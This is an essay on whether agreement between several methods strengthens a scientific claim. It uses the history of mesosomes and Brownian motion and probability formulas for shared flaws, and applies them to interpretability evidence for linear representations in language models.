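Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can usually tell whether their four conditions hold, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how far the conditions fail. Climate modeling centers, for example, often reuse one another's code. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by how similar their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall were, and could recover much of how the models were related from this output alone. Models from the same institution came out close together, as did successive versions of a single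 model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere program.

Two climate models can produce similar output because both are accurate, so shared errors are better evidence of a shared flaw. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler compared the errors that 24 models made in simulating the climate of the twentieth century. They estimated that the 24 models contained as much separate information as 7.5 to 9 independent ones, depending on the method of calculation.

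This shows that counting models can exaggerate the weight of their agreement about threefold. It does not show that their shared conclusions are wrong, and some evidence for those conclusions does not come from models. Researchers could make this calculation because they could check each model's errors against weather records. Interpretability researchers also share tools, but they have no comparable record of which features a large language model really represents.

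### One reliable method or several that agree

If independence is so hard to establish, it may be better to ask how reliable each method is. The philosopher Robert Hudson drew this conclusion from the mesosome episode. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he argued that microbiologists had used what he called *reliable process reasoning*, which means trusting a result to the extent that there is reason to think the process behind it represents things faithfully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that they would never have believed in mesosomes if they had gone by agreement between methods. They believed in mesosomes because they considered electron microscopy reliable, and changed their minds when experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes.

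Hudson was responding to the philosopher Sylvia Culp, who had responded to Rasmussen. Rasmussen regarded mesosomes as a case in which robustness had failed, since microscopists had spent 15 years interpreting images from a variety of preparation techniques as evidence for them. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, answered that a fuller reading of the research shows the opposite, because the more robust body of data was eventually against mesosomes and microscopists were right to reject them on that basis.

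Culp's answer needs a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of data is more robust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that nobody has produced one. Without such a measure, it is too easy to decide after the dispute that the winning side had the more varied evidence. Real evidence often conflicts, as it did here, and advice to trust what several methods agree on does not help much when several other methods disagree.

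Nanninga's experiment seems to support Hudson. Nanninga compared frozen cells with and without fixation, which tested mesosomes more directly than another set of agreeing images could have. The encyclopedia describes a similar view, on which researchers showed that mesosomes were artifacts by ordinary reasoning about cause and effect. On this view, they found that the fixative produced the structures much as they might find that a drug causes a rash, and they needed no special principle about agreement.

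But scientists also need a reason to consider a process reliable. The sociologist Harry Collins described a circle in which scientists trust data because a good instrument produced it, and consider the instrument good because it produces the right data. Culp argued in a later paper that scientists can escape this circle when instruments that work differently and depend on different assumptions give the same result, because the agreement supports both the result and the instruments. Her example was DNA sequencing, where techniques based on different chemical processes often give the same sequence.

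Researchers can also escape the circle without relying on agreement between two kinds of microscope. Yeast cells could still grow after being frozen and thawed, which suggests that freezing did not badly disrupt their structure. Dubochet and colleagues found that cutting frozen bacteria severely damaged them, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so the researchers could recognize it and account for it.

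In Nanninga's work, however, agreement did help establish freeze-fracturing, the method that Hudson's account relies on. Freeze-fracture images were hard to interpret at first. The inventors of the technique thought that cells broke along the surfaces of their membranes, while Daniel Branton argued that the break split each membrane down the middle. Nanninga tested this partly by embedding fractured cells in the conventional way, slicing them and examining the slices. The results supported Branton. The conventional technique had misled people about mesosomes but was good enough to help settle this different question about membranes, so a technique's reliability, like its independence, depends on the claim being tested.

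Hudson's account is also doubtful as a general description of how scientists work. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, report that scientists often explicitly look for converging results, and that reviewers often hold up a paper until it includes another line of support. So scientists value agreement, though they could be valuing it too highly.

Hudson and Culp disagree less than it first appears. Hudson is right that a single well-understood method can outweigh many doubtful ones, but researchers often come to understand a method well by comparing it with others, as Culp argues. Freezing was so informative because it left out the chemical under suspicion. Using another microscope on cells fixed the same way would have added one more agreeing result without testing that suspicion.

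## Counting the rival explanations that agreement rules out

The two explanations of mesosomes led to opposite predictions about Nanninga's frozen, unfixed cells. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, based a general account of agreement on this kind of contrast. He argued that getting the same result with a further method supports a claim when the claim predicts that result and a rival explanation, which earlier results had not ruled out, predicts a different one. The result also counts against the rival. On this account, the methods can be very similar as long as they differ in the respect that makes the rival predict a different result.

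### Brownian motion, one rival at a time

Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In June 1827 the botanist Robert Brown examined pollen from the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* in water under a microscope. The pollen grains contained much smaller particles, and many of these were moving. Physicists now attribute the motion to water molecules striking each particle unevenly from all sides. Brown did not have this explanation, but he had several others and spent the next two years testing them.

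The particles in *Clarkia* pollen are unusually large and oblong, so the motion might have been peculiar to them. Brown (1828), in *A brief account of microscopical observations*, reports that pollen from many other plant families contained particles of other shapes, some spherical, that also moved. The motion might also have been a sign of life, but particles from dead plants moved too, even when the plants had been kept as dried specimens for a hundred years.

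For a while Brown thought that only male reproductive material showed the motion, and he was confident enough to use it as a test for male organs. Botanists disagreed about whether mosses and horsetails had sexual organs, so he looked at the parts that some of them took to be male. The particles there moved as he expected. If he had stopped there, his results from flowering plants, mosses and horsetails would all have supported a false idea. But then he accidentally crushed some horsetail seeds, which greatly increased the number of moving particles, and he abandoned the test after finding them in crushed moss leaves too.

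Brown next supposed that the particles were the building blocks of living matter, as some naturalists believed. Animal tissue, plant tissue, gum resins and coal all fitted this idea. Window glass did not, because he saw the same motion when he crushed a piece and looked at it under the microscope. He saw it again in powdered metals, meteorites and a fragment of the Sphinx. He also burned wood, wool, hair and muscle and dropped the remains in water, and the particles moved as they had before burning.

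Other writers suggested more ordinary causes, such as evaporation or attraction and repulsion between the particles. Brown (1829), in *Additional Remarks on Active Molecules*, describes an experiment that tested both. He shook a little water containing particles with almond oil, which does not mix with water and evaporates very slowly. This produced drops of water as small as 1/2000 of an inch across, sealed in oil. Drops that small would have evaporated within a minute in air, but in the oil they lasted more than an hour. Some contained only one particle, which moved as vigorously as before with no neighbors to attract or repel it. Brown also reversed the experiment by mixing a little oil into the water. Tiny oil drops sat almost still on the surface while the particles deeper down kept moving, so the cause was not acting at the surface.

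After all this, Brown still called them motions "for which I am unable to account". In 1828, he had found small moving spheres in nearly everything he crushed, and had supposed that they were elementary units which made up the larger moving particles. A year later he regretted having insisted on this conjecture so much. His many agreeing results gave it little support, because small fragments of glass, coal and pollen would jitter in water whether or not they were elementary units.

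Later researchers ruled out more rival explanations for Brownian motion. Perrin (1910) reports in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy tested whether vibrations caused the motion by comparing a quiet place in the country at night with a spot near a busy street by day. Gouy also let the liquid reach an even temperature, so that convection currents would die down, and cut the light a thousandfold. None of this made any noticeable difference. Neighboring particles also moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them in roughly the same direction.

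Perrin wrote that Gouy's work left the agitation of molecules as the only imaginable cause of Brownian motion. But the right cause may be one that nobody has imagined. Perrin's own experiments depended less on a complete list of rival explanations. He reasoned that if molecules drive the motion, a suspension of equal grains should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, only far more quickly, and that the rate of thinning would give Avogadro's number. He then used a microscope to count grains of gamboge, a yellow plant resin, at different heights.

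As far as anyone knew before the experiment, the grains might have spread out evenly or all sunk to the bottom, which would have implied an absurdly small or large value for Avogadro's number. Perrin's values lay between 6.5 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³, close to the 6.2 × 10²³ that physicists had calculated from the viscosity of gases. They stayed in this range when he varied the volume of the grains fiftyfold and when he replaced the water with a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous. Someone who blamed the jittering on an unknown source of agitation could explain why the grains moved, but had no reason to expect this number.

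Changes that do affect the motion are also informative. Smaller particles move more than larger ones, and the motion varies with the liquid's temperature, as the molecular explanation predicts.

### How much one elimination adds

Schupbach expresses his account in terms of probability. Let E be the results so far, R the new result, H the claim and H′ the rival. Both H and H′ must explain E, and they must compete with each other. He measures how well a hypothesis h explains a piece of evidence e by

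explanatory power = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] ÷ [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

which runs from −1 to 1. A new method discriminates between H and H′ if, given E, H explains R with a power close to 1 and H′ explains the *absence* of R with a power close to 1. Schupbach proves that R is then almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. If R occurs, H′ drops out and H becomes more probable.

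How much more depends on how seriously people took the rival. Suppose that after the experiments with pollen someone gives the molecular explanation a probability of 20%, a vital force in living matter 50%, and everything else 30%. Then Brown observes the motion in powdered glass, which eliminates the vital force. If everything else predicts this result as firmly as the molecular explanation does, the molecular explanation rises to

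20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

If the vital force had started at 5%, the molecular explanation at 20%, and everything else at 75%, the same experiment would have raised the molecular explanation to only 21%. Even a laborious experiment adds little support for the remaining explanations if it only rules out one that hardly anyone believed.

A rival explanation can be compatible with the claim. Molecules and a vital force could both be moving the pollen, but Schupbach counts them as competitors because someone who accepts either one no longer needs the other to explain the motion. Ruling out the vital force then gives the molecular explanation support that the earlier observations could not, since a vital force would also have explained them.

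### Whether the methods have to be independent

Schupbach rejects independence as the test of useful variety because the experiments on Brownian motion were far from independent. In 1827 Brown used the same lens throughout and put both pollen and powdered rock in water. If something about the water had misled him in one case, it would probably have misled him in the other, so the errors were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. The results were also linked because, if the motion came from something in pollen, seeing it in one kind of pollen would give more reason to expect it in the next.

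These experiments don't fit the looser standard that more independent methods are better, either. To find out whether life causes the motion, an experimenter should replace living matter with dead matter and keep everything else the same. If she also changed the microscope, the liquid and the lighting, her experiments would be more independent, but if the motion stopped, she would not know which change had stopped it.

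Stegenga and Menon accept that results are often linked if the claim is false, because another hypothesis may explain them all. They reply that independence when the claim is false is only one of their four conditions, and they still consider the four together a good account of one kind of independent evidence.

The two positions are compatible, because a guarantee that applies under certain conditions does not exclude gains when those conditions fail. Brown's experiments seem to show such gains. In practice, naming a rival and designing a test for it is often easier than checking Stegenga and Menon's conditions. But Schupbach's account does not protect against a rival missing from the list. A microbiologist in 1960 who had not thought of damage from fixation could have eliminated every alternative on her list and still have believed in mesosomes.

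### Why theoretical models are harder

Schupbach meant his account to also cover theoretical models. When biologists derive the Volterra principle again without one of the original simplifications, they rule out the rival explanation that this simplification produced the result. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for a large class of models.

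Her objection builds on her earlier point that the truth of a result does not by itself explain why several models imply it. If two models of an epidemic both predict that some measure will eradicate a disease, the truth of that prediction explains their agreement only if both models are adequate for answering this question, and not just by luck.

This addition causes trouble when the models contradict each other. Harris takes an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who had used it to defend Schupbach's account. Two climate simulations represent cloud formation differently, and both imply that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the earth by more than 2 °C. If a scientist thinks that at most one of the cloud formulas can be adequate, she cannot explain the agreement by saying that both simulations are adequate. If she thinks that the difference between the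 formulas is irrelevant to the result, she already expects the simulations to agree, so there is no rival that predicts disagreement. Harris argues that not knowing which of these is right does not help her, because either the claim that both simulations are adequate or the rival will still be missing.

That last step seems too quick. A scientist who is unsure whether the cloud formula matters might give 30% to the hypothesis that the formula is irrelevant and both simulations are correct, 30% to the hypothesis that the result came from the first formula and will disappear with the second, and 40% to everything else. If the second simulation gives the same result, that rules out the first formula as the source, and the probability that both simulations are correct rises to at least 30/70, or 43%, which is the kind of gain Schupbach described.

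Harris also argues that agreement can count even when nobody can explain it in Schupbach's way. Imagine a detective who knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder. Everyone she questions names the same suspect, and she has no reason to suspect they coordinated their answers. Each answer makes it more likely that she has heard from the witness. In the same way, the more models agree, the more likely it may be that at least one of them is adequate. This requires some reason to think that the collection contains an adequate model, and Harris acknowledges that such a reason can be hard to find.

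Harris discusses a more practical objection from another philosopher, Ryan O'Loughlin. Existing climate models differ in so many ways at once that comparing them rarely isolates any particular rival explanation. Interpretability research programs also differ in many ways at once, so their agreement may count somewhat against many rival explanations without ruling out any of them. A comparison that changes one thing at a time can be more informative, even if it looks less impressive.

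### What a shared flaw does to the odds

A simple formula combines Wimsatt's multiplication of errors with the possibility of a shared flaw. Suppose that n programs all report a claim, and assume for now that every program would report it if it were true. If it is false, they could still all report it in either of two ways. With probability s, they have a shared flaw that makes all of them report it. Otherwise each program errs independently with probability a, and all of them err with probability aⁿ. The probability of unanimous agreement on a false claim is therefore

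s + (1 − s)aⁿ

and the likelihood ratio is

1 ÷ [s + (1 − s)aⁿ]

As more programs agree, aⁿ shrinks toward zero, but s does not change. However many programs there are, the ratio can never exceed 1/s.

Suppose a = 0.2, meaning that without a shared flaw each program would wrongly report a false claim one time in five, and that the starting belief in the claim is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If s, the chance of a shared flaw, is zero, the probability that five programs all wrongly report a false claim is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The likelihood ratio is then 3,125, which raises the odds to about 781 to 1 and belief to 99.9%. If s is 0.1, the ratio for the same five programs is only about 10, and belief rises to 71%. If s is 0.01, the ratio is about 97, and belief rises to 96%.

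| Programs that agree | Belief if s = 0 | Belief if s = 0.01 | Belief if s = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| 2 | 86% | 83% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 96% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% | 71% |

Two programs with a 1% chance of a shared flaw provide stronger evidence than any number of programs with a 10% chance. When the chance of a shared flaw, s, is 10%, going from three programs to ten raises confidence in the finding by less than two percentage points. Raising confidence from 20% to 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 76, which is possible only if s is below about 1.3%.

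Schupbach's account suggests how to reduce s, the probability that, if the claim is false, some flaw would make every program report it anyway. Suppose s is 0.1, with 0.09 coming from one suspected flaw and 0.01 from all the others. Someone then runs a test that the claim is sure to pass if it is true and sure to fail if the suspected flaw produced it. If the claim passes, the ratio for the five programs and the test together is about 97, even if all the other ways of being wrong would have let the claim pass. This one test raises belief in the claim from 71% to 96%, which no number of additional programs with the same flaw could have done.

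Real tests are seldom this decisive. If the claim had a 20% chance of passing despite the suspected flaw, the ratio would be about 35 and belief would rise to 90%. That is still a large gain, so a test can be worth running without meeting Schupbach's strict standard.

### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that programs always report true claims is generous. Suppose instead that each program detects a true claim only 80% of the time, independently of the others, and that s is 0.1. Two or three agreeing programs then raise belief from 20% to about 54%, but five raise it to only 45%, and ten to 21%. Belief falls because all ten programs would detect a true claim only about 11% of the time, while a shared flaw would make them unanimous every time. If methods are known to miss true claims, we should expect a few negative results and be suspicious of a perfect record.

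The formula also assumes that a shared flaw affects either every program or none. But three of five programs might rely on the same tool while the other two do not. A rough correction is to count those three as one program when considering flaws in that tool. For other flaws, the programs may still count separately, or all five may count as one if, for example, they have all adopted the same mistaken definition.

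The formula also holds only if the programs reported the same claim and the negative results are known. If teams publish only positive results, a reader who sees five of them does not know how many attempts were made. The published reports are then more likely to agree on a false claim than the formula implies.

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows s. Interpretability researchers cannot estimate it from past errors, as climate scientists can, so a figure such as 0.1 is a judgment. Stating the judgment is still useful, because someone who starts at 20% confidence and claims to reach 99% through agreement must believe that the chance of a shared flaw is below about 0.25%. It may be easier to see that this is too optimistic than to judge the 99% directly.

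### When the results are estimates

The formula applies to yes-or-no claims, but programs may instead estimate a quantity, such as the share of a model's answers that depend on a certain direction. Dependence similarly limits what they can learn from each other's estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as fewer independent ones. They also note that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

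The simplest case has n estimates that are equally precise, with errors that have the same correlation r between every pair. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear association, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. If each error has variance v, the variance of the average error is

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

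m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r. Suppose ten teams make estimates that are typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by about 3 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ten estimates would be worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and the average would typically be off by more than 7 points. A hundred teams would be worth 1.98 independent ones, and no number of teams could be worth more than 2.

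Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. Pennell and Reichler estimated that their 24 climate models were equivalent to 7.5 to 9 independent ones. If every pair of models were equally correlated, that estimate would correspond to a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10. Adding more models of the same kind could then never raise the equivalent number of independent models above about 10 to 14.

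### Rivals to a claim about a direction

To apply this to interpretability, researchers need a list of rival explanations for a specific claim. A typical claim is that a network uses a certain direction for a concept. This implies that the direction tracks the concept and that later parts of the network use the direction. Each implication has its own rival explanations.

To find out whether a probe for French is detecting accented letters instead, a researcher can test it on French sentences without accents and Spanish sentences with many of them. The French sentences should score higher if the probe tracks French, and the Spanish ones should if it tracks accents. This test takes little effort and can rule out a rival explanation, as Robert Brown did when he saw powdered glass move in water like pollen particles, which showed that the motion didn't require a vital force.

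Each test checks for a different rival explanation, so passing one does not make up for skipping another. The table lists the main rivals and a test for each. The predictions are simplified, and in practice most of these tests shift the odds between the claim and the rival without settling which is correct.

| Rival explanation | Kind of test | Expected result if the claim is true | Expected result if the rival is true |
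|---|---|---|---|
| The direction tracks something that often accompanies the concept | Use inputs that have one without the other | Scores follow the concept | Scores follow the accompanying property |
| The direction fits only the data that researchers used to find it | Keep the direction fixed and try new kinds of input | It still tracks the concept | It no longer does |
| The probe can learn almost any labels | Train the same probe on randomly assigned labels | Accuracy is much lower | Accuracy is about as high |
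| The method finds such directions in any network | Run a null test on a network with random weights | No comparable direction appears | A comparable direction appears |
| The information is present, but the network does not use it | Change activations along the direction during a run | The output changes as predicted | The output stays the same |
| Any change of that size would have the same effect | Make equally large changes in random directions | The effect is absent or much weaker | The effect is similar |
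| The effect occurs only in states the network never reaches in ordinary use | Copy in activations from ordinary runs | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| The network normally relies on something else | Delete the direction during ordinary runs | The network handles the concept less well | Little changes |

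## Linear directions: whether the programs found the same thing

Evidence from several programs can multiply the odds of a claim only if all of it bears on that claim. Since 2013, researchers have supported the linear representation hypothesis with word-vector arithmetic, probes, steering and mathematical proofs. Victor Veitch, who co-wrote one of the main theoretical papers, said in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that he soon stopped asking whether the hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it meant.

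### Arithmetic on word vectors

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that a model learns for each word from large amounts of text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Researchers turned this into a test in which they complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to ...". They subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the vector for "woman", and look for the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result.

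According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on tests of this kind but less than 30% on a larger test from 2016. Whether the vectors seemed to have regular steps therefore depended heavily on which relations the test covered. Word vectors are also a fixed list with one entry per word, whatever the context, so they can show that a direction exists but not that a network uses it to compute anything.

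### A network that learned Othello

Probes provided stronger evidence. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small network to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from sequences of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, recovered the position of the discs from its activations with high accuracy. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear directions.

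In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reversed this conclusion by probing for "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) and "yours" instead of black and white. They trained a probe at each of the network's eight layers.

| Method | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always guess the most common state of a square | 61.8% | 61.8% |
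| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the discs are described. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the network stores m and t along two directions, and a linear probe calls the disc black when am + bt + c is positive. The two cases in which the disc is black require a + b + c and −a − b + c to be positive, and adding them shows that c must be positive. The two cases in which it is white require a − b + c and −a + b + c to be negative, so c must also be negative. No linear probe can therefore get all four cases right, even though the activations contain the information needed to work out the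 color.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test cases, they changed one disc by adding a probe direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, about as few as with the earlier, more complicated method based on non-linear probes. Late in the game, however, the network often computed the right moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may have a shortcut for crowded boards as well as the method that uses the board.

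Defenders of linear directions have more chances to succeed if they can redescribe a feature after a failure, so a success should raise confidence less. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". If a neuron's activity equals the square of a distance, one researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance and another a linear representation of distance squared. In the Othello case, other evidence supports the new description. Some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, and the interventions succeeded when they could have failed.

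*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical probe accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. They asked whether models learn the board at all, and a model that stored it non-linearly would also count, so this agreement does not automatically extend to the claim that models represent the board as linear directions.

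### Steering with a direction

Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. Researchers often find the direction by collecting pairs of prompts, one that shows a behavior and one that does not, and averaging the differences between their activations. In 2023 researchers used such directions to make text more positive or less toxic. In 2024 Anthropic researchers strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which steered the model's answers toward the bridge.

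These successes are less uniform than the best-known examples suggest. Earlier work had found that steering helped on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's behavior and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences within the prompt pairs pointed in similar directions, and better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. This is plausible, although prompts that illustrate a behavior inconsistently might produce the same pattern.

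Braun also derived steering vectors for the same behaviors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Two teams that both succeed in steering a behavior may therefore have found different directions, and neither can assume its direction is the one the model normally uses.

### What the proofs establish

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three meanings of "linear representation". In the *subspace* sense, the vector from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". In the *measurement* sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the *intervention* sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated concepts.

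They proved that these senses are connected at a language model's last layer, where the model turns an activation into a prediction. The model stores a list of numbers γ(y) for each word y. If the last activation is λ, the probability that the next word is y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Comparing two words gives

log [P(queen) ÷ P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, like the score of a linear probe. If the steps from male to female words are all parallel, the same direction measures gender for every pair of words.

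The best direction for steering a concept may differ from the direction that measures it. Suppose that the step from male to female is (1, 0) and the step from English to French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation favors female words and French words equally. A vector that changes gender alone must have a dot product of zero with (1, 1). One such vector is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction that measures gender. Park and colleagues showed that the two directions coincide under a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently.

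Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 found shared directions for many concepts, including gender and translation from English to French, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The right angles they observed are weaker support, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports finding them "practically everywhere". The theorems describe what follows if a concept has parallel steps, and experiments have to establish which concepts do. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* reports that training to predict the next word promotes linear representations in a simplified mathematical model of language, which is a reason to expect that some concepts have parallel steps.

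A more recent argument, from Saurez, Lee and Har's *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), is based on the design of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers pass information along partly through linear connections, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. Saurez, Lee and Har prove that if a feature can be read through such a connection, the relevant information lies in the same *subspace* in every context. A subspace is a flat region, such as a line or plane, through the origin of activation space.

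The proof is correct but assumes much of what we want to know. It applies to "communicable" features, which a weighted sum of the activation must be able to recover. That immediately implies that the information lies along the direction of the weights. A transformer can also use features that no single weighted sum recovers, because its layers contain non-linear steps. For example, such a step could compute the color of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move.

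Saurez and colleagues also trained small transformers to do division in an arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, but replaced the usual linear output with a small non-linear network. The transformers reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the transformer happened to arrange the numbers in circles, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. This suggests that an ordinary model's linear output is one reason its last layer is linearly readable. It is weaker evidence about earlier layers, whose activations pass through further non-linear steps before they reach the output.

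### Whether this is evidence for one claim

Lee and colleagues note that the main proofs apply to the last layer of a network, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in middle layers. One study looked at six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and flattery, in a model with 28 layers, and found that probes and steering worked best at layer 15. Studies of sentiment also found the strongest effects in the middle layers and a decline toward the end. If a linear output were the main reason for linear directions, we would expect the clearest directions right before the output. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem. Until someone explains it, the proofs and the experiments do little to support each other.

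Even at a single layer, probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is therefore a family of claims. For example, the probe and the steering vector at the last layer might both be (1, 1). If we multiply the first number in every last-layer activation by 10 and divide the first number in every word's output vector by 10, their dot products stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the steering vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1), so the angle between them grows from zero to about 79 degrees.

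Yao and colleagues conclude that two such claims may both be correct without supporting each other. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of angles, but cross-checks between reading and steering can still be informative. The Othello researchers used their probe weights as steering vectors, and the steering worked. The mathematics didn't guarantee this, so the result is evidence that the reading and steering directions were close enough in that network. The work on the origins of linear representations also suggests that training can give ordinary angles a special status, which would make such successes less surprising.

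Features with the same label can also differ. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of gender. One looked at the change from words like "king" to words like "queen", and the other looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Finding a direction for the first gives little assurance about the second.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that requires a researcher to specify the model, the place in it, the feature, the data, how to label the feature, how to score mistakes and how much error to tolerate. Under this definition, the model has *formed* a linear representation of the feature if weighted sums of the activation, plus constants, predict the labels within that tolerance. It *uses* the representation if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output.

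Under this definition, whether the Othello network represents a distinction linearly depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. With a tolerance of 5%, the distinction between the current player's discs and the opponent's is linear from the third layer onward, but the distinction between black and white is not linear in any layer. With a tolerance of 30%, both are linear from the second layer onward. Two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network represents color linearly.

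By this standard, exact agreement between studies is rare, because few studies in the survey's table of supporting evidence examine the same feature in the same model. Two studies of gender, translation and several other concepts match closely, since both examined the last layer of the same LLaMA-2 model, but Veitch is an author of both. Two other teams found directions for truthfulness in a larger LLaMA-2 model.

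Whether findings support the same claim or different ones can greatly affect how much they raise confidence. Suppose five independent lines of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If they all support one claim, they multiply its odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises a belief of 20% to 99.6%. If they support five unrelated claims, each belief rises only from 20% to 50%. The real situation is in between, because finding a direction for one feature is some reason to expect one for a similar feature. How strong a reason depends on how often that expectation fails.

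### Circles, spirals and missing relations

The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several cases in which the simple picture of one direction per feature fails.

| What researchers found | Feature | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Days of the week and months | GPT-2, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Spiral | Elements in the periodic table | Llama 3 70B |
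| Concentric shells | Position in a sequence | A small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer |
| No linear relation | Facts whose parts seldom occur together in training text, such as a company and its CEO | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

The evidence for circles is the most developed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar SAE directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

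A two-dimensional pattern is a counterexample only if it cannot be described as two separate features. Latitude and longitude, for example, can be described separately if they vary independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent of each other or never occur together. Real activations do not meet this definition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circle for weekdays ranked ninth.

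They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. In the early layers, moving an activation to another day's position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 problems, although it also has a weekday circle, so a network can form a representation without being able to use it for a task it seems suited to. Later work has disputed whether even Mistral and Llama use the circle to do the addition.

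The circles are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single number stored along one direction, but a linear probe can still recognize a single day. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so on a probe pointing toward Monday, Tuesday and Sunday get 62% of Monday's score and the other four days get negative scores. A threshold at 80% of Monday's score would therefore pick out Monday correctly. A researcher who tests only whether a probe can recognize Monday would report a direction, one who plots all seven days would report a circle, and both would be right.

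Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether one fixed linear formula could turn a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, into its activation for the related object, such as the capital. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data and failed for rarer ones. The result suggests that the published evidence is a favorable sample, though failing to find a linear relation doesn't prove that the model uses a non-linear one. Researchers tend to study familiar concepts such as gender, sentiment and capital cities, which may be the ones most likely to have clear directions. One would therefore expect many successes with such concepts even if most rare concepts had no direction.

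### Whether a small subspace is enough

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that circles and spirals are still linear in an important sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that his team's earlier definition had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important. Under that second idea, a network combines features by adding their vectors, and lengthening a vector intensifies its feature without changing its meaning. A circle can meet both conditions if each point on it marks a direction. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace.

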